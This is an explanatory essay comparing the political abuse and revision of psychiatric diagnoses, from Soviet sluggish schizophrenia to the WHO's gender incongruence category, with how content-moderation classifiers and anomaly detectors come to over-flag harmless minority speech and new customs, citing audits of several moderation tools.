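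The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Psychiatry* recounts that doctors diagnosed the mathematician Leonid Plyushch with sluggish schizophrenia and "reformist delusions" after he signed an open letter against a political trial. In a memoir that Schacht quotes, Plyushch describes meeting Snezhnevsky in prison. Plyushch asked for objective tests and for a psychiatrist he or his wife trusted. Snezhnevsky answered that brain recordings, psychological tests and biochemistry proved nothing, and asked why Plyushch did not trust the doctors he already had.

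The courts offered no better chance to reply. The American delegation interviewed people whom the courts had committed. All but one said the court had tried them in their absence, and only one had met a defence lawyer. The law required a review of each patient twice a year, but these usually took less than ten minutes.

*The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (Reddaway, 1989) recounts a case from the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya*. In March 1989, a former timber-yard director named Sobolev expressed "undesirable ideas" at an election meeting. A Communist Party official telephoned the deputy police chief, who telephoned a psychiatrist, who signed the order without examining Sobolev or ever having seen him. The psychiatrist later said, "What's one to do, if one's given an order?"

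### What the Americans found in 1989

In 1971, the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled psychiatric reports on other dissidents to the West, which gave foreign psychiatrists evidence to examine. The Soviet government treated the criticism that followed as hostility. A 1976 official paper in Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017) blames "pro-Zionist elements" for the stance of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the Soviet practice in 1977. In January 1983, the official Soviet society resigned from the association before the other members could expel it, complaining of a "slanderous campaign".

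Six years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the government admitted an American team of 26, including 14 psychiatrists. The team had asked to see 37 people it suspected the state had confined for political reasons. The authorities released 17 of them in the three months before the team arrived. The team interviewed 27 people in all, 24 of whom Soviet doctors had diagnosed with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder.

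- **Already released (12 people):** the team concluded that the authorities had confined 11 of them for essentially political reasons, such as handing out banned literature, according to Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*.
- **Still in hospital (15 people):** the team found severe psychotic disorders in nine. Five had no mental disorder, by the count in *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* (1990), though Human Rights Watch's account implies six.

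These figures do not show how common the abuse was, because the Americans had sought out suspicious cases. Someone who seemed healthy when interviewed in 1989 may also have been ill when he entered hospital years before. The Soviets replied that the visitors had believed whatever the patients told them. But the visitors did find nine patients psychotic, and the Soviet diagnoses listed political opinions as symptoms.

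Reddaway, who belonged to the delegation, reports that the Soviet psychiatric leaders who admitted anything spoke of a few accidental "hyperdiagnoses" by over-cautious doctors. This account has some basis, because Soviet doctors used a broader idea of schizophrenia and applied it to plenty of people with no interest in politics. That broader idea explains why a Soviet psychiatrist might have seen illness where an American saw none, but not why the police so often arrested the patient first, or why doctors declared so many patients fit for release soon after foreigners asked to see them.

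Individual doctors are harder to judge. Schacht thinks Snezhnevsky probably didn't design the category to lock up critics, and suggests that in a country with independent courts it would have been one more disputed theory. William Carpenter, a psychiatrist on the American team, recalled hearing that provincial doctors were too poorly trained to question a diagnosis from Moscow. Others knew what they were doing and feared dismissal or prosecution if they refused, although Reddaway says that many found unheroic ways to avoid taking part. Carpenter also argued that the state didn't need the diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia, since it could have misused any manual, including the DSM. He is probably right about the officials who gave the orders, but the broad definition would still have made it easier for doctors to comply without believing they were lying.

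The practice declined because the Soviet foreign ministry, which was trying to improve the country's reputation for human rights, pushed for reform against the resistance of the psychiatric leadership. The authorities quietly released about 70 activists in 1986 and 1987 and repealed the law against slandering the state in April 1989. That October, the World Psychiatric Association met in Athens to decide whether to readmit the Soviet society. Western delegates demanded an admission first, and a foreign ministry official conceded that under earlier political conditions "psychiatric abuse occurred for non-medical, including political, reasons". The association then readmitted the society conditionally. Most of the men who had run Soviet psychiatry kept their posts. Van Voren reports that in 2021 the association publicly congratulated Anatoly Smulevich, a leading researcher on sluggish schizophrenia,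 on his ninetieth birthday.

### Gender incongruence and the WHO

The WHO listed "transsexualism" and "gender identity disorder of childhood" among mental and behavioural disorders in ICD-10. In ICD-11, published in June 2018, it replaced them with "gender incongruence", which it placed in a new chapter on sexual health. *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses* gives the definition as a marked and persistent mismatch between the gender a person experiences and the sex assigned at birth. Unconventional behaviour alone, such as a boy liking dresses, does not qualify.

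A WHO working group proposed the change after reviewing research published since 1992. *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood* quotes the group's conclusion that it was time to "abandon the psychopathological model of transgender people". The group traced that model to ideas about sexual deviance from the 1940s. It also observed that some people who seek gender reassignment are neither distressed nor impaired, particularly adolescents in accepting surroundings. Under the test Robert Spitzer applied to homosexuality, these people have no mental disorder. Others do feel distress, and a study in Mexico City examined how much of it came from stigma.

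The group dropped "fetishistic transvestism", reasoning that cross-dressing alone or with a willing partner harms nobody and need not distress anyone. But it kept the paraphilic disorders, which include a persistent sexual interest in children, in the mental disorders chapter. According to *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases*, it judged that these still met the general requirements for a mental disorder.

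The WHO kept a category for gender incongruence to preserve access to care. Being gay requires no medical treatment, but some transgender people want hormones or surgery, and insurers and public health services commonly require a diagnosis before they pay. Deleting the entry, as the American Psychiatric Association had eventually done with homosexuality, could have taken treatment away from the people the change was supposed to help.

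Some critics think this did not go far enough. *Gender Identity* argues that defining gender diversity as an illness or abnormality is unfounded and discriminatory, that the suffering comes from society, and that ICD-11 only partly solved the problem. The category for children is especially contentious. Children do not receive hormones or surgery before puberty, so access to care is a weaker reason for diagnosing them, though a diagnosis may still help a family find a specialist. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood* describes the group's compromise, which kept the category but tightened the criteria to reduce false positives.

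Critics on the opposite side object that the WHO, by no longer requiring distress or impairment, removed what made the condition a medical matter. Many people come to clinics because they are distressed, and the American Psychiatric Association still lists "gender dysphoria" in the DSM, with distress or impairment central to the definition. If neither is necessary, a sceptic may ask what the doctor is treating and how a clinician should decide who will benefit from an irreversible operation. One answer is that the ICD also covers pregnancy, which is not an illness but often calls for medical care. This answers the question about classification, but which treatments help which patients is a separate question that moving an entry between chapters could not settle.

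Transgender people had more say in this process than people given the earlier diagnoses. The WHO published its draft for comment, and researchers surveyed stakeholders about the proposed criteria. Some psychiatrists also supported the change. *Gender (r)evolution and contemporary psychiatry* (Furlong and Janca, 2022) called it "a step in the right direction".

### Honest error and political abuse

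In each case, experts started with a role that other people expected someone to fill: the obedient slave, the contented citizen, or the man or woman whose gender matched their body. They treated departure from that role as evidence of a fault in the person. Cartwright and the Soviet psychiatrists also discounted complaints about the role itself. Cartwright prescribed whipping for an enslaved man he considered sulky "without cause", and the Soviet psychiatrists labeled a citizen who wrote too many letters about injustice "paranoial".

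The diagnoses had different consequences for the people who received them. Some transgender people sought the old ICD diagnosis because it gave them access to treatment, even if they disliked having it classed as a mental disorder. Drapetomania offered no comparable benefit, and people diagnosed with sluggish schizophrenia could lose their freedom.

The sincerity of the experts does not separate honest error from abuse, because a sincere diagnosis can do as much damage as a cynical one. Cartwright seems to have believed what he wrote, and his theory still served slave owners. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* finds two motives in states that use psychiatry against opponents. One is convenience, since a government need not answer the arguments of someone considered mad. The other is ideology, because officials who think they live in the best possible society may really believe that only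 a sick person would oppose it.

How experts respond to a challenge is a better guide. The WHO's working group revised its category after reviewing evidence and asking for comments. American psychiatrists gave up the diagnosis of homosexuality more slowly and under pressure, but they let their critics speak first. Plyushch asked for a doctor he trusted and did not get one, and the Soviet government jailed psychiatrists who exposed the practice.

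The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A better definition can correct a category that doctors apply in good faith, but it would not have protected Sobolev, whose psychiatrist took instructions by telephone. The legal scholar Richard Bonnie argues in Psychiatric News' *Rift Changed U.S. Psychiatry* that society should set the criteria for treating people against their will and that someone independent of the psychiatrist should review each decision.

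## How does a classifier come to flag a harmless new practice?

The psychiatrists who classified homosexuality as an illness relied on a loose definition, an unrepresentative group of patients, and colleagues who shared their assumptions. Engineers who build a harm classifier can make the same mistakes, because they also write a definition, collect examples, and ask people to judge them. The classifier then repeats any mistake on every post it processes.

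Suppose that living funerals catch on. At a living funeral, a healthy person invites friends to a farewell party and listens to the speeches that people usually give after a death. People start posting sentences such as "Planning my funeral this week, so excited." Most readers find the custom odd, but a growing minority practice it, and it hurts nobody. However, someone who is considering suicide might also write about their own funeral, so a platform has good reason to look out for such posts.

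### The definition and the examples

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier it offers developers for screening text. The classifier's self-harm category covers text that graphically describes self-harm or shows support for it. A cheerful post about one's own funeral does neither on a plain reading, but it is close enough that somebody has to decide whether it belongs in the category. People who write a definition can't settle such a case in advance if they have never heard of the custom. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of their categories are subjective, and that they designed the categories to fit data drawn largely from the United States.

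Many platform rules also depend on what the author meant. According to *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Instagram may allow hate speech that a user shares in order to challenge it, but asks the user to make that intention clear. People who follow a new custom have to explain themselves in a way that people who follow an established one rarely do. Even then, the classifier usually receives only the words. ToxicBERT, for example, labelled "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

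Once they have a definition, the engineers need examples, and harmful ones are hard to find. Only 0.04% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so the team used an early version of the classifier to select much of the material. Annotators received some random items, some that the early version scored as probably harmful, and some whose scores were most uncertain. About 40% of the items chosen in this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% in a purely random sample.

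This method can help or hurt a new practice. The early classifier will pick out posts about living funerals because they look suspicious, so annotators will see plenty of them. The next version will improve if the annotators mark these posts as harmless, but if they mark them as self-harm, it will make the same mistake with more confidence. The randomly chosen posts will hardly correct that mistake, because a practice that makes up 0.05% of posts appears about once in a random sample of 2,000.

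### The annotators

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. For 85% of the comments, the five raters did not all agree. The researchers deliberately included many borderline comments, so people would probably agree more often about an ordinary sample. Still, a classifier needs labels for borderline comments too, and those labels depend on who rates them.

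The study suggests that hiring annotators from a minority to protect its customs could backfire. With other factors held constant, the odds that a rater called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if the rater identified as LGBTQ+. Such annotators may well recognise a reclaimed slur or an in-joke that others miss, but their labels could also make the classifier stricter overall.

OpenAI's team held regular sessions on cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, and then made the instructions more precise. Inconsistent labels make a classifier harder to train, so it is sensible to reduce disagreement, but disagreement can also be an early sign that a norm is changing. The team also trained separate models on two halves of the data and looked for labels that the models did not predict. An annotator who knows about living funerals and marks them as harmless when colleagues do not will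 produce this kind of mismatch. An auditor may then learn from the label or correct it.

### How a word comes to stand for harm

Training adjusts the program until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The program will use any feature that tends to accompany the label, even one that has nothing to do with harm.

Suppose that 1,000 posts on a platform mention living funerals, 950 by people who enjoy the custom and 50 by people in danger. Engineers who search for self-harm content collect 40 of the posts by people in danger and only 10 of the harmless ones. In their training data, 80% of the posts that mention living funerals come from people in danger, although the true share on the platform is 5%. The classifier is never trained on the other 940 harmless posts, so it learns that the phrase is a strong sign of self-harm. Irving Bieber's analysts drew their conclusions about gay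 men from a sample with the same flaw.

An OpenAI classifier scored the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful even when the text contained nothing else about immigrants. Markov and colleagues suspect the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were hateful or otherwise undesired. Earlier versions also classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The hash sign raised the hate score too, probably because many of the hateful examples were short tweets.

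Names for minority groups are especially prone to this. *SS-BERT* (2021) cites research which found that these words appear much more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so classifiers treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A new practice is likely to have the same problem at first, because few people follow it and many may mock or condemn it. A classifier that learns from the mockery can then flag people who follow the practice just for naming it.

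Engineers can repair a known association by adding harmless examples. OpenAI's team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a "black blanket", which did not. Adding 69,000 such examples made the classifier better at detecting hate but did not remove all the bias. "Gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could still raise the score for sexual content. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports a similar partial success with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Engineers also have to know which words need this repair, and nobody has listed them for customs that are only a few months old.

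The usual checks may miss the problem. Markov and colleagues tested which words the classifier relied on by deleting words from training examples one at a time for as long as the score stayed high. They concluded that about 97% of the remaining fragments really were unsafe, which is reassuring about common insults and threats. But they reached that figure with the help of other companies' classifiers and keyword lists, and this comparison cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share.

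Word lists can also flag harmless language. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) point out in *Evolving Hate Speech Online* that Hatebase, a database of hateful terms, includes "India", a word people nearly always use harmlessly. They wanted to keep such lists up to date by adding words that people use in similar contexts to known insults. With "India" on the list, the method would have added the names of other countries, so they removed it beforehand. They then checked the new candidates by hand and rejected 36% of them.

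Newer classifiers may avoid some of this because they read a written policy along with each post. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained one on posts that had opposite labels under different policies, so it could succeed only by reading the policy. On hate speech, it did slightly better overall than GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. A platform using such a classifier can add a sentence about living funerals to its policy and see the effect at once, without collecting new examples.

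That is a real improvement, though the definition itself can still be wrong. A program that follows an outdated policy exactly will repeat the policy's mistakes, as a conscientious psychiatrist did with the 1968 manual. The training method also needs policies clear enough that different readers almost always reach the same answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues concede that this may not be possible for highly subjective categories, and people are likely to disagree most about norms that are still forming.

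### Thresholds, and what an average conceals

Large platforms often set several thresholds, so the program may remove the highest-scoring posts automatically and send less certain ones to human reviewers. A reviewer who has been to a living funeral might see the mistake immediately. But according to Chakrabarti and colleagues, platforms mostly do not let frontline reviewers use discretion, because they want predictable decisions.

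A high score is also weaker evidence of toxicity than it seems. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, when Perspective rated a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed.

Engineers usually describe a classifier's performance with two numbers. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful:

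precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a platform receives a million posts. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of ordinary harmless posts, but it flags 20% of posts about living funerals.

| | Posts | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| **Harmless, ordinary** | 970,000 | 1% | 9,700 |
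| **Harmless, about living funerals** | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |

The classifier makes 9,700 + 4,000 = 13,700 false positives, so its precision is 9,000 ÷ 22,700, or about 40%. Posts about living funerals make up 2% of all posts but 29% of the false positives.

The higher error rate for posts about living funerals barely shows in the overall false positive rate, which is 1.4% (13,700 of 990,000 harmless posts). That rate would be 1.0% if the classifier treated living funerals like any other subject. An engineer who monitors only the overall rate sees a difference of 0.4 percentage points, even though a harmless post about living funerals is 20 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless post about something else. If each post on a subject carries the same independent risk, someone who writes ten harmless posts about living funerals has an 89% chance of at least one flag, compared with about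 10% for ten harmless posts on other subjects.

Precision falls further when the harm is rarer. At the rate of self-harm that OpenAI found in its prompts, a million items would include 400 harmful ones. A classifier that caught 90% of them and flagged 1% of everything else would find 360 and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would be 3.5%.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes, in its analysis of errors in AI-labelled data, that reading a random sample of the flagged items measures precision directly. In the example above, a sample of 200 flagged posts would include about 35 on living funerals. But to notice the pattern, the reviewer would have to know that the custom is harmless and sort the errors by subject. A reviewer who applied the old rule would count those 35 posts as correct flags.

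Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would also miss more people in danger. Chakrabarti and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between some of the models they tested. On harassment, GPT-4o made no false accusations but found only 17% of the cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, found 87%, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

Whether a mistaken flag is worse than a missed one depends on what the platform does after flagging. If it only shows a helpline number, a mistaken flag does the user very little harm, and a low threshold for flagging suicide risk seems right. The same threshold is much harder to defend if the platform deletes the post or suspends the account.

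### When the right label changes

A classifier that worked well at first can become wrong later. To describe how, engineers write x for an item and y for its correct label. The probability of meeting a particular item with a particular label is then

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes how common each kind of item is, and p(y | x) is the probability that the label is correct for a given item. Concept drift is a change in either one. It is called virtual drift if only p(x) changes, and real drift if p(y | x) changes.

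*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) applies these terms to comments on a German newspaper's website. Virtual drift happens when readers start writing about a new subject, such as a pandemic, while real drift happens when the editors decide to tolerate ruder comments or a new law forbids some comments. The researchers consider virtual drift more likely in moderation and found that it can do a lot of damage.

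Researchers trained a classifier on comments from before November 2019 and tested it on comments from the following months. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.655 in November to 0.473 in June 2020, as words such as "corona" and "lockdown" became common. The score of a second classifier, whose training data included some comments from the later months, fell less, from 0.693 to 0.572. The researchers could measure the decline only because professional moderators had read every comment and recorded a decision.

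A changed norm is real drift. Suppose the newspaper's readers stop minding mild swear words. They post the same comments as before, in the same numbers, but the right decision about some of them is now different. A program cannot detect this from the comments alone, because anything it can calculate from them, such as their length, their vocabulary or the share that mention football, has the same distribution as before. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, state more generally that nobody can detect a change in p(y | x) without labels if p(x) stays the same. They trace such changes to "hidden context", information that affects the right label but is missing from the data. What people currently consider acceptable is an example.

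Both parts often change together. Imagine that 1,000 people in danger and 100 living-funeral enthusiasts write about their own funerals in one year. A post on the subject then has a 91% chance of coming from someone in danger. A few years later the first group is the same size, but there are 9,000 enthusiasts, so the chance has fallen to 10%. A program that monitors p(x) will detect that the posts have become nine times as common, but it can't distinguish a spreading custom from an increase in suicidal people, because either would produce more posts.

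In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several drift detectors on artificial data with changes of known timing and type. A detector that used only the inputs detected a change in their distribution, p(x), within 1,000 items, but missed every change in the rule connecting inputs to labels. A detector that also used labels found those changes, but when the labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 items late, its detections were delayed by exactly the same amount.

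For moderation, the delay could be much longer than a few thousand posts. Annotators label new posts according to the company's current policy. Until the company revises that policy, new labels will agree with the old ones, and even a good detector will find no change. Someone who compared psychiatrists' diagnoses of gay men in 1960 and 1970 would have had the same difficulty.

The word "drift" also covers two different kinds of change. Living funerals change what a post about a funeral is likely to mean. Homosexuality was already healthy before 1973, when psychiatrists changed the label they considered correct. The equations treat the two cases alike, so they can describe a change of label but can't show whether the new label is better.

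### Anomaly detectors and the merely rare

An anomaly detector avoids the mistakes that annotators can make, but it flags a new practice simply because the practice is new.

The classifier estimates an item's probability, p(x), and gives the item a score of −log p(x). Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) call this score "surprisal" in *When lookout sees crackle*, because it is high when an item is improbable. An emerging norm is by definition a minority practice, so it usually starts with a high score.

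On a hypothetical messaging service, a few couples who live apart begin to leave a video call running all night. The service handles a million actions a day, and these calls at first make up 0.05% of them. Its detector flags any type of action that makes up less than 0.5% of the total, which corresponds to a score above 5.3 (using natural logarithms). The table shows the practice growing to 5%, both when engineers never update the detector and when they keep retraining it on recent data.

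| Share of activity | Score after retraining | Daily flags, retrained | Daily flags, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05%** | 7.6 | 500 | 500 |
| **0.2%** | 6.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **0.4%** | 5.5 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **1%** | 4.6 | 0 | 10,000 |
| **5%** | 3.0 | 0 | 50,000 |

Without updates, the detector keeps giving every overnight call its original score of 7.6, so false alarms increase as the practice spreads. With retraining, false alarms also increase at first, but once the practice passes 0.5%, the detector treats it as normal and the alarms stop.

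Retraining stops the detector from flagging the couples, but it would do the same for criminals. Suppose the growing practice is a fraud in which accounts send investment advice to hundreds of strangers. If it follows the same path from 0.05% to 5%, it gets the same scores, and the retrained detector stops flagging it just as it reaches many victims. Fraudsters who know this could flood the service with messages to pass the threshold sooner.

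Engineers can improve the detector by taking context into account. Ruff and colleagues note that one dollar might have been a normal price for an Apple share before 1997 but would be an anomaly today. A detector could likewise compare overnight calls with the habits of couples who live apart. If such calls make up 40% of those couples' activity, the anomaly score drops from 7.6 to 0.9. But the same adjustment makes fraud look normal among fraudsters, so someone still has to decide which groups may set their own standard for what is normal.

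Other refinements can make a detector more likely to flag a new custom. Some detectors look for clusters of similar events, because related network attacks often occur in clusters. A custom that spreads by imitation also produces a sudden cluster of similar behaviour, which the detector could flag as a coordinated campaign. Some detectors also flag a fixed share of items. Hyndman and colleagues note that their method should flag this share even if the data contain no anomalies. At 1%, the service would flag about 10,000 of its million daily actions however well everyone behaved.

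Better statistics would not solve the basic problem. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that even a model with exactly the right probabilities may fail to detect the anomalies people care about. The estimate of 0.05% for the overnight calls was correct from the start, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of danger.

### Removed posts and missing evidence

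Leaving posts up gives a platform evidence about whether they are harmful. If it allows living-funeral posts, its engineers can see whether readers complain, whether friends respond with alarm or congratulations, and whether the author is still posting happily a month later. If it removes the posts at once, the engineers have none of this evidence, which could show them that the removals were wrong.

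Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say it arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow.

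The proof uses a simple example that can be described in terms of loans. Nine tenths of a bank's applicants belong to one group and one tenth to another, and all of them would repay. The bank's first model happens to favour the smaller group, so the bank lends only to them. They all repay, which seems to confirm the model. Retraining therefore pushes the model to favour the smaller group as strongly as possible and to give the other 90% the lowest scores it can. More data of the same kind would never correct this.

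The example is extreme, and moderation can leave more evidence in place. In the precision example, the classifier flagged 20% of the posts about living funerals and left the rest up. The loop becomes serious when the classifier catches nearly every post on a subject, or when users stop posting about it. Users may make the problem worse by replacing obvious words with code words, because people who really are evading moderators do that too.

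Companies can also use past moderation decisions as training labels, which is worse than having no evidence. Kumar and colleagues report that Perspective was trained partly on moderators' decisions on Wikipedia. If moderators wrongly removed posts about a new custom last year, and this year's classifier is trained on those removals, the training data will label those posts as harmful.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some of the missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, as a partial remedy. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right. It would have been a poor way to correct the diagnosis of homosexuality as a disorder, because so many psychiatrists agreed on it. People who could contradict the experts may also keep quiet, as most gay psychiatrists did. A user who expects to be suspended has good reason to do the same.

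Filtering training data with a classifier can carry the gap into language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes how researchers used Perspective to remove toxic text from a model's training data, then to score the model's output. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the passages that Perspective flagged, compared with 4.1% of those flagged for a model trained on unfiltered data. Part of that rise may occur because the filter worked: when a model writes fewer open insults, doubtful cases make up more of the flagged passages. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged passages and judged 32% to be false positives and another 34% to be unclear.

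Outsiders have even less data than the company. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) examined the data platforms give researchers and found that posts drop out of it when they are taken down. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts in the study became inaccessible within weeks. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Many of the missing posts had already reached more than 100,000 plays.

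Some of those posts disappeared because their authors deleted them or made their accounts private. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used Twitter data that showed when the platform had suspended an account but not who had deleted an individual tweet. With such data, a researcher who saved a harmless post about a living funeral and later found it gone could not tell whether a classifier or the author had removed it.

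## How often do moderation systems flag harmless minority speech and new movements?

Outsiders cannot see most of what a platform removes, but several companies let anyone submit text to their moderation tools. Researchers can submit thousands of texts that people have judged harmless and count how many a tool flags. Nearly all of these tests concern long-established groups, such as Muslims or gay people, so they measure an old bias rather than a reaction to something new. The evidence on new customs and movements is more limited, consisting of a few experiments with changing language and a series of incidents, mostly on Meta's Facebook and Instagram.

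### Five tools and nine groups

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five tools: Perspective, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit; a moderation tool from Google Cloud; OpenAI's moderation service; Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama model trained for moderation; and Claude, Anthropic's general model, with a moderation prompt that Anthropic supplies.

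The researchers sent each tool 543,859 short texts, mainly online comments and tweets, and 23,722 longer ones, mainly summaries of films and television episodes. Human raters had labelled the short texts. For films and episodes, the researchers used age ratings as labels, reasoning that a tool should not flag the summary of a film suitable for thirteen-year-olds. They then tagged the texts about any of nine groups.

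On the short texts, OpenAI's service and Llama Guard each flagged about 20% of the harmless items, and Claude flagged about 60%. On the longer texts, the rates were 3% for OpenAI's service, 6% for Llama Guard and 8% for Claude. Some of Claude's 60% may not be errors, because the raters looked for toxic or hateful language, while Anthropic's prompt also covers subjects such as weapons and illegal drugs.

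The table shows how the odds of a false flag change when a harmless text concerns a particular group. The figures are derived from the study's regression, which controls for text length, slurs or slang, and whether the text came from the short or the long collection. A figure of 2.0 means the odds double, and 1.0 means no difference.

| Harmless text about | Claude | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
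| **Non-Christian religions** | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| **Women** | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| **White people** | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| **Men** | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **Non-white people** | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| **Disability** | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **LGBT people** | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| **Christians** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| **Straight people** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three tools did worst on text about religions other than Christianity. Straight people and Christians were the only groups for which Proebsting and colleagues found no overall excess of false flags. But the tools were more likely to falsely flag text about white people than text about non-white people, so they did not consistently favour majorities. Naming almost any group seems to raise the risk of a false flag, perhaps because people who name groups online are often arguing about them.

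The researchers also read 50 wrongly flagged short texts for each tool. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Claude's and 26 of Llama Guard's. They found biased remarks about a group in 23 of OpenAI's 50 texts, although the original raters had judged them harmless. Some of these "false" flags were probably correct, so the error rates are somewhat overstated.

In the most extreme result, OpenAI's service flagged harmless longer texts about men five times as often as harmless longer texts in general. Almost half of the texts about men (384 of 784) came from a collection OpenAI made for moderation, compared with 13% of the texts about women. The film and television summaries were probably easier to judge than the texts in that collection, so the higher rate may be due more to the source of the texts than to their subject.

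The clearest evidence of bias comes from short phrases that differ in a single word, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". Perspective's typical score for harmless LGBT phrases was 3.6 times its typical score for all harmless phrases, and OpenAI's service wrongly flagged them 3.6 times as often as the average. OpenAI had trained its classifier on phrases like these, and for most groups the false flags had almost disappeared. Both tools also scored phrases about straight people too high, though by less, so any mention of sexual orientation seems to raise the score.

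When the tools wrongly flagged text, the category of harm they assigned often matched a stereotype. They tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about gay or straight people as sexual. These associations are all old, so the test can't show how the same tools would handle text about a custom that began last year.

### Religious and conservative speakers

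The same test gives some support to Christians' complaints about moderation. OpenAI's service had somewhat higher odds of wrongly flagging harmless text about Christians, though Claude and Llama Guard had lower odds. Google Cloud's tool raised its score for such text by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than for any other group. That tool has a category called "religion and belief", so a high score may only reflect the text's subject. But a company that blocked every text with a high score in any category would block harmless religious text, such as prayers.

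Proebsting and colleagues did not separate conservative from liberal politics. Oliver Haimson and colleagues (2021) asked about conservatives specifically in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*. All three groups reported removals more often than other users did. Conservatives' removed posts included misinformation and offensive or allegedly offensive material. Transgender people often said that platforms had removed their posts as "adult" even though the posts followed the rules. Users were describing their own posts, so these accounts may be too generous.

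*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 Twitter users active around the 2020 American election. Twitter was later 4.4 times as likely to suspend those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when an all-Republican panel rated the sites. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced the gap, although the study does not show that every suspension was right.

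The same caution applies to complaints from any group. Even when a group's removal rate is high, someone has to check what the platform removed to find out how many of the removals were mistakes.

### Reclaimed slurs and drag queens

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility, as many gay people now do with "queer". Reclaiming a word changes a norm within a minority while most outsiders still follow the old one. Tests of reclaimed slurs are therefore more relevant to new norms than tests of group names, although the best-known examples of reclaiming are decades old.

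*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn et al., 2024) tested five language models on sentences built from 109 templates that use LGBTQ slurs without contempt. Gender-queer annotators, a group that includes non-binary people, rated how harmful each sentence would be depending on who wrote it. The models did worst on sentences that appeared to come from members of the group the slur targets, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less out of 1. F1 tends to be low when few items are harmful, as was probably true here, so these scores make the models look worse than their error rates would. Still, the models tended to flag harmless sentences by the people a rule against slurs should protect.

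MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition for researchers within the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA, asked teams to build programs that decide whether a tweet in Italian, Spanish or English uses an LGBTQ term in a reclaimed way. This is difficult because the same words can be friendly from one person and hostile from another. A platform could look for clues in the user's profile, but hostile users can also add a rainbow flag to their profiles.

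Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues made the problem famous with *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021). They used Perspective to score tweets by well-known American drag queens and other public figures, including white nationalists. The drag queens' average toxicity scores ranged from about 17% to 38%, and the white nationalists' from about 21% to 29%, so many drag queens scored as more toxic than white nationalists. The researchers explain that drag queens often trade mock insults to show affection, which also prepares them for hostility from others.

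Perspective measured rudeness, and some of the drag queens' tweets were rude if taken literally. A white nationalist can argue politely for expelling a minority. The scores may therefore have measured tone fairly but still been a very poor guide to harm. They were also averages for whole accounts, so they don't show how many tweets a platform would have removed.

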